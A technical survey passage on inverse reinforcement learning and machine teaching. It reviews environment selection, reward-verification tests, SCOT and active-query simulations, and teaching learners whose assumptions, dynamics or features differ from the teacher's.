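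When a learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm picks, at each step, the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of possible rewards. If the initial volume is V, then n·ln(V/ε) greedy choices remove at least as much volume, to within ε, as any strategy can guarantee with n choices.

A learner that can change part of the reward does not have to change the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parallel parking and the unknown part might cover courtesy to other drivers. In each state of the paper's environment, the agent can stay or move to a reference state with reward zero. If the person stays in a state whose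 known reward is −0.3, the unknown reward there must be at least 0.3.

The learner can run a binary search in all states at once by varying the known reward. Eight tasks narrow each unknown reward from the range between −1 and 1 to an interval less than 0.01 wide. They also reveal the scale of the unknown rewards, because the known reward serves as a unit of measurement.

This works because the learner designs the environment as well as the known reward. If no action had any effect in the environment, every policy would be optimal whatever the known reward, and the learner would find out nothing. More generally, Amin and colleagues showed that the learner cannot identify the reward's component along a direction in weight space if all policies have the same feature counts along it, much as in the theorem about spans. If feature counts vary along every direction, the learner can identify the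 unknown reward by changing only the known one, but less accurately when the variation is small.

If the learner cannot choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues let it propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only when that policy's loss exceeds ε. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and chooses policies using the weights at its centre. Every mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller one. It makes at most order d²·log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is now the number of weights. In the worst case, any algorithm must make at least order d·log(1/ε) mistakes. When the same task keeps coming back, the learner can repeat the demonstrated policy without identifying the reward.

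### How many environments a noisy demonstrator needs

With two actions, an optimal policy provides one bit of information per state, so a learner with no prior knowledge of the rewards needs roughly log₂(1/ε) environments to find them to within ε. The exact action probabilities of a noisy demonstrator contain much more information, but in one environment they still don't determine the reward, because shaping can change it without changing the probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved this for a demonstrator that receives a bonus for unpredictability, and so takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. The value of each state can be chosen freely, which leaves n free numbers when there are n states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

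Two environments can be enough to fix all these numbers. Because the reward is the same in both, the two policies give a system of linear equations for the state values, with one equation per state and action. If the transitions or discount factors differ enough between the environments, the system determines the state values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows both policies exactly and knows the size of the bonus.

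In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) replaced the exact policies with a finite number of trajectories. Their learner first cycles through a list of environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most information in directions where its estimate is still uncertain. An environment is informative about a direction if a small change of the weights in that direction would noticeably change the demonstrator's behaviour.

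After the initial phase, the theorem's bound on the policy loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the total number of trajectories. The rate depends on how many directions the list exposes, not on the list's length, although the length does affect how long the initial phase takes. A learner that kept cycling through 100 environments, only one of which was informative, would waste 99 of every 100 visits. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the learner knows how noisy the demonstrator is.

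For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term that further demonstrations do not reduce. Villin and colleagues trace this term to directions that affect behaviour in the new environment but that no environment on the list exposes. Only a list that exposes more of these directions can reduce it. If each added environment exposes at least one new direction, a teacher needs at most as many environments as there are features to expose everything that a longer list could.

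### Testing a learner in two environments

A test of a robot's reward can also cover more than one environment. For a known, finite list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the strict inequalities that define the aligned reward set in each. They also proved that two specially built environments are enough to verify a robot for the infinite family of all environments with the same states and reward.

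The tester must know its own reward in every state, be able to build two environments with any transitions it chooses, and see the robot's complete policy in both. The robot must act optimally for some reward that depends only on the state.

The test uses the same gambles as Amin and Singh's search. Rescale the tester's rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In every other state s, the robot can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. In the low environment, p is slightly below the rescaled reward R(s), and in the high environment it is slightly above:

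p(low) = R(s) − δ and p(high) = R(s) + δ, where δ = ε(1 − γ)/2

Probabilities below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1. The robot passes if it stays in all these states in the low environment and gambles in all of them in the high one.

To see why this works, let m and M be the robot's own rewards for the tester's worst and best states, and r its reward for another state. Its choices show that

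m + p(low)·(M − m) ≤ r ≤ m + p(high)·(M − m)

Since p(low) is smaller than p(high), M cannot be less than m. If M is greater than m, the robot agrees with the tester on the best and worst states, and its rescaled reward for every other state is within δ of the tester's. An error of δ per step changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The robot's preferred policy is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), which equals ε.

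Suppose white, grey and red states have rewards of −1, −4 and −2. If we rescale rewards so that grey is 0 and white is 1, red is worth 0.667. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.05, so the gamble from red leads to white with probability 61.7% in the low environment and 71.7% in the other. A robot that values red at −3, or 0.333 after rescaling, takes the gamble in the low environment and fails.

The guarantee doesn't cover a robot whose reward is constant (M = m), which may pass by luck, because Brown and colleagues' proof divides by the range of the robot's rewards. They also let the discount factor γ vary across the family, but δ depends on γ. A test built for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 guarantees only that the loss is at most 10 when γ = 0.99, so the tester needs to know the highest discount factor in the family.

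An acceptable robot can also fail in the low environment. For example, a robot fails there if its rescaled value for red is 0.587 instead of 0.667. Its error is 0.08 per step in red and zero elsewhere, so at γ = 0.9 its loss can never exceed 0.8.

Amin and Singh's learner needs more environments as the required precision increases because it has to search for the point of indifference, as with the cut-off between 0 and 1. The tester always needs two because it already knows where that point should be. A teacher also knows this, and demonstrating its own policy in the low and high environments would give the learner the same inequalities. Any non-constant reward that satisfies them is within δ of the teacher's after rescaling.

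In teaching, the teacher shows the right action and relies on the learner to infer the right reward from it, whereas in testing, the tester supplies only a situation and the robot chooses the action. The robot passes or fails, and the tester gets no estimate of its reward. The same test has to work for every robot, however the robot acquired its reward.

Without assuming that the robot acts optimally for some reward, a tester who sees only individual actions can never be certain. Brown and colleagues proved this with a robot that acts at random. If there are four actions and one is right in each state, the robot has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering five questions correctly. More questions make a lucky pass less likely, but no finite number rules it out.

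## Simulations of chosen, random and queried demonstrations

The theorems on set cover limit how bad greedy selection can be, but they don't determine how many demonstrations an ordinary task takes or how much a teacher would lose by choosing them at random. Researchers have measured both in simulations, mostly in grids small enough for a computer to calculate the optimal policy and the policy loss exactly.

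### Chosen and random starting points

Cakmak and Lopes tested their volume method on two maps, with two tasks on each. On the first map, the agent had to cross light and dark grey squares to reach a star in one corner. Both shades carried the same penalty in Task 1, and dark grey carried a larger one in Task 2. The second map had a star in one corner and a diamond in another, and the agent could finish at either. The star and diamond gave equal rewards in Task 3, and the diamond gave a larger reward in Task 4.

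On the first map, the method chose a single trajectory for each task, starting where two routes to the star were about equally good, because the demonstrator's choice is most revealing there. On the second map, one trajectory was not enough, since a trip to the star could also mean that the demonstrator wanted to avoid the diamond. So the method chose several trajectories, starting near where the better destination changes.

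Cakmak and Lopes compared this with a teacher that followed the same optimal policy from random starting squares. For the learner to do about equally well, the random teacher had to give on average 16 times as many demonstrations on the first map and 8 times as many on the second. They judged the learner by how often its actions agreed with the true policy.

Such ratios depend on how rare the informative starting points are. In the six-cell grid, only a demonstration from the top right corner, one of five possible starts, shows that the demonstrator goes around the grey cell. A teacher who chooses the start needs one demonstration, while a teacher who draws starts at random needs five on average. If a larger map still had only one such start, the ratio would grow with the number of squares. A ratio of 16 for a task that one trajectory can teach suggests that about one start in 16 was informative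 enough. The ratio reflects the map as much as the method, and Cakmak and Lopes used only two maps.

### SCOT, the volume method and random pairs

Brown and Niekum ran a larger comparison on 20 random nine-by-nine grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95, and a demonstration was a single state-action pair. The same learner then looked for the reward that made the chosen demonstrations most likely, using a random search of 10,000 steps. Brown and Niekum recorded the policy loss and the share of cells in which the learner took a wrong action. The averages were:

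| Method | Pairs chosen | Wrong actions | Policy loss | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume method, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 44.1% | 1.722 | 248 |
| Volume method, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume method, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 |
| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.97 |
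| SCOT with redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12.4 |

The random sets were about as large as SCOT's, so the difference in accuracy comes from which pairs the learner saw, not how many. On average, the learner got about eight of the 81 cells wrong after random pairs and about 0.5 wrong after SCOT's. Brown and Niekum write that they drew 20 random pairs, but their table lists 17.7. Repeats probably explain the gap, since 20 random draws from 81 cells hit about 17.8 different cells on average.

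Brown and Niekum also conclude that SCOT needs far fewer pairs than random sampling. That may well be true, but they tested only one size of random set, so the results don't show how many random pairs would have matched SCOT's accuracy. The random sets had a policy loss of only 0.015 despite their 10% error rate, so most of the wrong actions must have been nearly as good as the right ones.

With ten million samples, the volume method left the learner with 15 wrong cells, less than twice as many as after random pairs, but the policy loss was 37 times as high. The method's main fault is that it stops too soon. It picked only half as many pairs as were chosen at random, so the higher loss doesn't mean that it picks worse pairs than chance does. Each tenfold increase in samples added between one and two pairs, as expected if the method stops when no sampled weights are left inside the cone. The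 smallest covers in these grids average at least 9.4 pairs, so some of the volume method's sets, which averaged 8.5, can't have been covers.

Keeping the redundant constraints made SCOT demonstrate 82% of all cells but did not lower the policy loss. Brown and Niekum attribute the slight drop in wrong actions to randomness in the learner's search.

Brown and Niekum also varied the number of features on a six-by-six grid, with six-step trajectories and 30 runs per setting. They made the teacher's policy deterministic to rule out the early stopping that ties cause. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose. With the volume method, which used a million samples, the number of demonstrations levelled off and even fell slightly. They report that this method consistently chose too few demonstrations from ten features upwards, so avoiding ties did not prevent this.

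### The polygon tower

Nobody computed the true minimum for those grids, so they can't show how far SCOT's sets were from it. The minimum is known for the polygon tower of Bharti and colleagues. With n = 6, the states cover rays in these directions:

| State | Directions of the rays it covers, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 180 |
| 3 | 0, 120, 240 |
| 4 | 0, 90, 180, 270 |
| 5 | 0, 72, 144, 216, 288 |
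| 6 | 0, 60, 120, 180, 240, 300 |

There are 12 different rays. Greedy selection starts with state 6, which covers six of them. State 5 then adds four, and state 4 adds the last two, at 90 and 270 degrees. No smaller set covers all 12, because only state 6 covers the ray at 60 degrees, only state 5 covers the one at 72, and only state 4 covers the one at 90.

Bharti and colleagues' proposition about the minimum reverses the divisibility condition. It selects the states that no other state divides, which for n = 6 are 2, 3 and 5. Those would miss the rays at 60, 90, 270 and 300 degrees. The proof instead keeps the states that do not divide any other state, which correctly gives 4, 5 and 6.

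Greedy selection always finds the minimum in the polygon tower, so the running times are more informative than the set sizes. They grew roughly as n^4.67, compared with a worst-case bound of n^6, so doubling n multiplied the time by about 25. In the diamond game, the time grew almost in proportion to the number of boards. The algorithm has to look at every board, but few distinct difference vectors remain for the linear programs and the set cover step.

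### Letting the learner ask

Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for active learners, on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. For each query, the learner named a state and received a 20-step optimal trajectory from there. They compared random queries with three strategies:

- **Entropy**, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009, queries the state where the learner is least sure how the demonstrator would act.
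- **Information gain**, from Cui and Niekum, makes the query that should change the learner's beliefs about the reward the most.
- **Value at risk** comes from Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner samples many rewards that fit the demonstrations so far and works out how much its current policy would lose under each of them. It queries the state where the 95th percentile of these losses is highest.

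The six-cell grid shows how value at risk works. Suppose the learner has seen the trajectory along the bottom row. The best action is then the same under every reward that remains possible, except in the top right corner. There, the detour is best under about half of these rewards and the route through grey is best under the rest, so whichever route the learner currently prefers is a mistake under about half of them. The value at risk is therefore positive in that corner and zero everywhere else. The learner asks about the corner and gets the trajectory that SCOT would have chosen.

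In the benchmark, the three strategies did about equally well in the first few queries. Later, value at risk and information gain did better than entropy, which ended up no better than random queries. Value at risk came close to SCOT's sequence.

### From a greedy set to a lower bound

Brown and Niekum present SCOT as a way to find a lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs. The size of the smallest teaching set would be such a bound, as it is in classification, but SCOT can return a larger set. In the earlier example with demonstrations X, Y and Z, greedy selection uses all three, while a learner that happened to query Y and Z would need only those two.

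Dividing the size of SCOT's set by the greedy factor H(m) gives a valid lower bound on the number of queries an active learner needs. For 20-step trajectories with four actions per state, H(m) is at most 4.68. If SCOT used ten trajectories, every active learner would need at least three queries, since 10/4.68 ≈ 2.1.

The bound is tighter with the actual value of m, which is the number of constraints that SCOT's first pick covers. If m were six, the bound would rise to 10/H(6) = 10/2.45 ≈ 4.1, or five queries. With only about 100 candidate trajectories per grid, a computer could probably find the smallest cover exactly, which would make the bound unnecessary.

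Even an exact minimum applies only to learners that must identify the class with certainty. The benchmark measured policy loss, which a learner can bring to zero with a lucky guess. SCOT's sequence isn't optimal for policy loss either, because it orders demonstrations by how many constraints they cover, not by how much loss they prevent.

The bound can also be much too low. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that an active learner may need arbitrarily many times more queries than a teacher needs examples. The cut-off between 0 and 1 is an example. Value at risk came close to SCOT in these grids, though nothing guaranteed that it would, which suggests that a learner there loses little by not knowing the reward in advance.

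### Where query strategies fail

Entropy queries showed the same weakness in later simulations. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), some entropy strategies beat random queries at first, then levelled off or fell behind, because entropy also includes uncertainty that no demonstration can remove. If two actions are equally good, a noisy demonstrator will choose either, and its next action stays unpredictable however often the learner queries it.

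Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, so all actions there are equivalent. A strategy that always queried the state with the highest action entropy got every demonstration from the jail, and these provided no useful information. The paper's own strategies found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

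The 2009 entropy strategy measures how unsure the learner is about the demonstrator's action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues give a two-state example in which this leads to a wasted query. In the first state, the learner knows that one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and that the other is worth 1. In the second state, each action is worth 3 with 90% probability and 2 otherwise. The strategy assigns 1 bit of uncertainty to the first state and 0.86 bits to the second, so it queries the first, even though the learner already knows which action is better there.

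Value at risk has performed better. Bajgar and colleagues compared it with new strategies that seek information about either the reward or whether the learner's current actions are right, nearly right or wrong. A noisy demonstrator answered each query with a single action. In eight-by-eight grids where every cell was a possible start, value at risk roughly matched the new strategies. In ten-by-ten grids with only two possible starts, it fell behind one that gives more weight to states the learner's policy visits often. That strategy reached zero loss by the fiftieth query. Its advantage came from the weighting, since a version without it did about as well as value at risk.

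Bajgar and colleagues also identify a flaw in value at risk. A high potential loss from some state may be due to a choice that comes much later, in which case the learner gains little from seeing the first action. This probably mattered less in Brown and Niekum's benchmark, where each answer was a 20-step trajectory that could include the later choice.

The advantage over random queries again depends on the environment. In one task that Brown and colleagues used to test value at risk, the learner showed an eight-step trajectory and the demonstrator marked its good and bad parts. In eight-by-eight grids with 48 features, value at risk was only slightly better than random choice. Brown and colleagues think the dense features made almost any query informative. In a grid with a barrier, random queries needed on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations as value at risk to bring the worst-case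 loss below 0.01. Information gain did better per query than value at risk in the task with marked trajectories, but it took 866 seconds per round, compared with a hundredth of a second for value at risk.

### Choosing environments and then feedback

Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), by Larian and colleagues, extends SCOT to a collection of environments that share a reward. Its universe is the set of all distinct constraints that the available feedback could reveal in any training environment. HSCOT first selects environments, repeatedly taking the one that can reveal the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments can reveal them all. It then selects individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

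Choosing environments first can increase the amount of feedback needed. Suppose there are four constraints. Environment A offers four demonstrations, each revealing a different constraint. Environment B offers one demonstration that reveals constraints 1 and 2, and environment C offers one that reveals 3 and 4. HSCOT picks A because that environment is enough to reveal all four constraints, but it then needs four demonstrations. A teacher who used B and C would need only two. HSCOT's choice fits Larian and colleagues' stated goal of minimising the number of environments first and the amount of feedback second.

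The simulations compared HSCOT with a uniform teacher, which gave the same amount of feedback but drew it at random across the training environments. The two domains were GridWorld, which consists of six-by-six grids, and LavaMiniGrid, where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. Each of the ten runs used 50 generated environments per domain, with the same reward weights but different layouts, and ten of them were held out for testing.

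In GridWorld, learners taught by HSCOT had no policy loss in the held-out environments with every kind of feedback. The uniform teacher's learners did substantially worse. In LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT's learners had almost no loss, and the uniform teacher's always had some. Random emergency stops were more informative than random comparisons there, because stops tend to happen just before the agent enters lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

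HSCOT also used fewer environments on average:

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The caption of the original table gives these numbers as out of 50 training environments, but ten were held out, leaving 40. The differences are small, and practically zero for corrections in LavaMiniGrid. The teaching sets must have been small too. If the uniform teacher drew each demonstration from a random training environment, it would need five or six demonstrations to reach 5.2 different environments, and seven or eight to reach 7.1. HSCOT's advantage therefore comes mostly from which environments and feedback it picks.

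Larian and colleagues also report that HSCOT covered every constraint, while the uniform teacher covered only a small fraction. HSCOT does so by design, since both of its stages run until nothing is left to cover. The result also depends on what counts as a constraint. They define the universe as every constraint that any kind of feedback could reveal, but emergency stops alone generally cannot reveal everything that comparisons can, so HSCOT could cover the universe with stops alone only if it was limited to constraints that stops can reveal.

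That would also explain why full coverage did not always prevent mistakes. In a set of LavaMiniGrid maps in the appendix, the learner taught with emergency stops had an average loss of 0.188 over all 50 environments, while learners taught with the other three kinds of feedback had no loss. The emergency-stop learner had seen every constraint that stops could give, but still had the wrong reward for many layouts.

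The uniform teacher is a weak baseline because it doesn't use its knowledge of the reward. Beating it shows that informed selection is better than random selection, but not that choosing environments first helps. A greedy algorithm that picked from all the feedback in all the environments at once would have been a more informative comparison. The held-out environments also came from the same generator as the training ones, so the experiment tests transfer only to new layouts of the same kind.

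### What small, fully known worlds can show

In a small grid, an experimenter can list every constraint and compute the loss of any policy, which is rarely possible for a real robot. Small grids are therefore useful for exposing failures. For example, a single jail cell is enough to prove that an entropy strategy can get stuck forever.

Simulations on small grids can also show how far a worst-case bound is from ordinary cases. Bajgar and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected number of queries their unweighted strategy needs to reach 90% confidence that its policy loses less than 0.1. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the noise level of their ten-by-ten grids, the limit is about 1.5 trillion queries. In the simulation, the weighted version reached that confidence after about 50 queries.

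Averages are harder to apply to other tasks. Chosen demonstrations beat random ones by a factor of 16 on one map and 8 on another, and the factor would change in a world with more or fewer informative states. A teacher with a real task would have to find out how many informative states it has, which the designer of a grid world gets to decide.

All of these learners also know the relevant features, and most of them learn from a demonstrator that never errs. Errors are a particular problem for small teaching sets because these repeat so little. SCOT, for example, stops as soon as each constraint has appeared once. If each of its 17 pairs had a 5% chance of showing a wrong action, all of them would be right only 42% of the time. If any were wrong, a learner that enforces every constraint could rule out the true reward. Bajgar and colleagues' learner can cope with a noisy demonstrator because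 it knows the noise level and can ask about the same state again.

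## Simulations of learners that differ from the one the teacher assumes

A learner with a known rule for choosing among the weights that fit the demonstrations may need less than a full cover, and how much less depends on the rule. On the six-cell grid, suppose the white weight is −1 and the learner knows that the grey weight is between −10 and 0. A cautious learner, which assumes the lowest grey weight that fits, starts at −10 and goes around the grey cell without any demonstrations. An optimistic learner, which assumes the highest, starts at 0 and needs the trajectory from the top right corner. Even with that trajectory, it settles on −2.539, where the detour and the direct route tie.

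A teacher can save demonstrations in this way only if its assumptions about the learner are correct. The learner may interpret the demonstrations differently than the teacher assumes, move differently or notice different features, so a set that is perfect for one learner can mislead another.

### Learners that know they are being taught

Brown and Niekum proposed Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) for a learner that knows its demonstrations come from a teacher. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning scores a reward R by how probable it makes the demonstrated actions. BIO-IRL adds a factor for how well chosen the demonstrations would be if R were the target:

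P(D | R) ∝ exp( −λ·gap(D, R) ) × ∏ P(a | s, R)

The product runs over the demonstrated pairs, and P(a | s, R) is the action's probability in the Boltzmann model. To find the gap, the learner runs SCOT as if R were the true reward and takes the same number of SCOT's demonstrations as it received from the teacher. It scores SCOT's set and the teacher's set from 0 to 1 by how closely their constraints match the full list for R, and the gap is the difference between the scores. λ is the learner's confidence that it has a good teacher. With λ = 0, BIO-IRL is the same as the ordinary method.

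Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a chain of orange, white and black cells, where an agent can move left or right. A chain with one cell of each colour, in that order, is enough to show the calculation. Let γ = 0.9, and let a move off either end leave the agent where it is. The teacher starts on white, steps right onto black and stays there. It might value only black, or it might value orange and black equally:

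| | Only black is worth 1 | Orange and black are both worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the full list | 3 | 4 |
| Revealed by the demonstration | 2 | 2 |
| Revealed by SCOT's first choice | 3 | 2 |
| Gap | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability of the demonstrated actions | 1 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood with λ = 1 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood with λ = 10 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

A teacher who valued only black would have started on orange and walked the whole chain, which reveals all three constraints. If orange and black are equally good, no single trajectory reveals more than two of the four constraints, so the teacher could not have chosen a better demonstration. The ordinary method favours the black-only reward by two to one, because a teacher who valued orange and black equally might as easily have stepped left. With λ = 10, BIO-IRL favours the equal reward by 14 to one. In Brown and Niekum's own chain, BIO-IRL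 likewise infers that orange and black are equally preferable to white.

Brown and Niekum then compared the two methods on a simulated task of moving a ball on a table into one of four corner bins. The reward had one weight for each bin and one for the table. For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT chose the demonstrations and both learners saw them one at a time. BIO-IRL learned more efficiently, as measured by both wrong actions and policy loss. This was the best possible case for BIO-IRL, because it also uses SCOT to model the teacher. They also set λ to 100, which amounts to near certainty about the teacher.

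### When the demonstrator is only acting

That certainty hurts the learner's performance if the demonstrator was not teaching. Suppose the demonstrator values only black and began on white because it happened to be there. The learner with λ = 10 will probably infer that orange is as good as black. If it later starts on orange, it will stay there and earn 0 instead of walking to black and earning 8.1.

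Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal person pursues the goal, and a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the robot. A robot is called literal or pedagogic after the kind of person it assumes. In their example, a robot knows that pavement is allowed and has to learn whether grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

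Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, and a pedagogic robot becomes certain. If the person was in fact literal and grass is allowed, both robots favor the wrong conclusion, but only the pedagogic one has ruled out the right one. If instead a literal robot watches a pedagogic person, it is just less sure than it could be.

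Milli and Dragan proved a ranking for every game in which the person and the robot share a payoff:

| Rank | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic | Pedagogic |
| 2 | Pedagogic | Literal |
| 3 | Literal | Literal |
| 4 | Literal | Pedagogic |

Each pair does at least as well as the next. The first and last steps hold because each robot is, by definition, the best response to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.

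From this they conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice. The ranking alone does not establish that, because the two mismatched pairs involve different people and a designer chooses only the robot. Suppose that with a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot earns 10 and the literal robot earns 5, and that with a literal person, they earn 4.9 and 5. These payoffs satisfy the ranking, but the pedagogic robot is better on average if more than about 2% of people are pedagogic.

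Demonstrations from 60 people provide stronger evidence. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even when the people were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. Real teachers did not behave quite as the pedagogic robot's model predicted.

### Learners with different dynamics

A learner may also be wrong about what the demonstrator was able to do. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, considered a teacher who shows the same demonstrations to several learners with different transition probabilities. In their example, there are five states:

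- From state 1, action a leads to state 2 and action b leads to state 3.
- From state 2, action a leads to state 4 and action b leads to state 5.
- States 3, 4 and 5 go on forever and pay 1, 0 and 2 per step.

Learner A's actions always succeed. When learner B takes action a in state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability p and otherwise stays in state 1.

Let γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05. Heading for state 5 from state 1 has a value of 16.2 for A and 5.6 for B, while going to state 3 has a value of 9 for both, so A should choose a and B should choose b.

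If the teacher demonstrates action a in state 1, B interprets the choice using its own dynamics. Because B usually fails to move, a is the better choice for it only if the reward in state 5 is at least 3.2 times the reward in state 3. The true ratio is 2, so B rules out the true reward. If the teacher demonstrates action b instead, A concludes that the ratio is at most 1.11, which is also wrong. A demonstration in state 2 gives no information about state 3, so no single set of demonstrations teaches both learners. B could avoid its error by interpreting the demonstration of a with A's dynamics, because a would then imply only that the ratio is at least 1.11.

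The conflict disappears if p is greater than (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11, because a is then the right choice for both. Lopes and Melo's formula gives a threshold of 0.14 because it omits a step of discounting on the way to state 3.

They conclude that one set of demonstrations can serve two learners if and only if the same policy is optimal for both. The "if" part is right, because the teacher can demonstrate that policy in every state. The "only if" part is too strict, because its proof assumes that a learner is indifferent between actions in any state where it has seen no demonstration. The learner may have learned enough from demonstrations in other states to choose between them.

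For example, suppose that in one state, action a takes learner A to a good ending and learner B to a bad one, while action b does the reverse. In a second state, action a takes both learners to the good ending and action b takes both to the bad one. A single demonstration in the second state shows both learners which ending is better, and each can then choose correctly in the first state, where their optimal actions differ. Lopes and Melo use much the same construction to prove another theorem in the paper.

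Their algorithm shows the whole class the trajectories that suit every learner and gives each learner the rest separately. They compared it with fully individual teaching and measured effort as demonstrated pairs per state:

| Task | Individual teaching | Class and individual combined |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth, where one learner cannot hold two objects | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Adding with a carried digit, where one learner forgets it | 0.625 | 0.625 |
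| Random environments | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both methods taught every learner perfectly. Teaching all learners as if they were the same took less effort, but in the worst cases it lost about half of the achievable value.

### Learners with different features

When the learner's features differ from those the teacher assumes, the most informative demonstration can be the worst one to show. Suppose a learner on the six-cell grid is colour-blind and sees only that it is in some cell, so it has a single weight c. The trajectory from the top right corner takes the long way to the exit. The learner can't see the reason for the detour, so it infers that c ≥ 0. But the demonstrator also walks towards the exit without bumping into walls, from which the learner infers that c ≤ 0. Only c = 0 satisfies both constraints, so the learner might wander over the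 white cells forever, with a policy loss of about 7.2.

A learner with normal sight learns less from the trajectory along the bottom row, which implies only that c ≤ 0. With a negative weight, the colour-blind learner takes a shortest path to the exit. That path may cross the grey cell, but if the true weights are −1 and −4, the learner's policy loss is at most 1.29.

An inferred reward of zero is at least a sign that something is wrong. Often there is no such sign, because a learner without the right feature can still find some reward that fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the learner only weighs its hypotheses against one another and doesn't account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

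Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla showed in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) that when the learner can't observe everything that determines the reward, a teacher may do better by not demonstrating its optimal policy. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent must move left or right at every step. The learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell, and it copies how often the teacher is there.

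The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image on the left visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner may copy that instead. With γ = 0.9 and a random start, the return is 6.20 if the learner guesses right and −6.20 if it guesses wrong. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the returns are 2.09 and −2.09. This improves the worst case but not the average, which is zero in both cases if the learner is equally likely to choose either side.

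Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk, with the true weights scaled to length 1:

ρ = the largest w\*·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot see

A vector is invisible if adding it to the feature counts changes nothing that the learner observes. If the learner matches all the counts it can see, the difference between its counts and the teacher's is invisible, so their returns differ by at most

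ρ × the length of μ(π of the teacher) − μ(π of the learner)

In the five-cell example, ρ is 1, the highest possible value, because the only visible feature has no weight. It falls to 0.77 if the learner can also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it can recognise the leftmost cell too.

This suggests teaching features before giving demonstrations. That could mean pointing out something a person had overlooked or installing a sensor on a robot. The algorithm repeatedly adds the available feature that lowers ρ the most. Haug and colleagues tested it on 100 random grids of 20 by 20 cells, each with 70 teachable features, and it did much better than adding features at random. Simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better, but it took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. Many learners also did well when ρ was high, so the bound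 is pessimistic.

### Teachers that watch the learner

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance, whereas a driving instructor watches the student and works on whatever goes wrong. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studied such a teacher for a learner that adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration. The learner compares the demonstration's feature counts with those of its own policy from the same starting state. It raises a feature's weight if the demonstration's count is higher and lowers the weight if the count is lower.

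An omniscient teacher knows this rule and the learner's current weights, and picks the demonstration that moves them closest to a target. Kamalaruban and colleagues proved that the learner's return comes within ε of the teacher's after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, because each demonstration shrinks the distance to the target by at least a constant factor. If each one shrank the distance by 10%, every 22 demonstrations would reduce it tenfold.

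The theorem requires that the learner can represent a good enough reward and that the teacher always has a demonstration that moves the weights almost straight towards the target. The permitted deviation is proportional to ε⁴, so halving ε divides it by 16. An environment with a fixed set of demonstrations may soon fail to meet this second condition.

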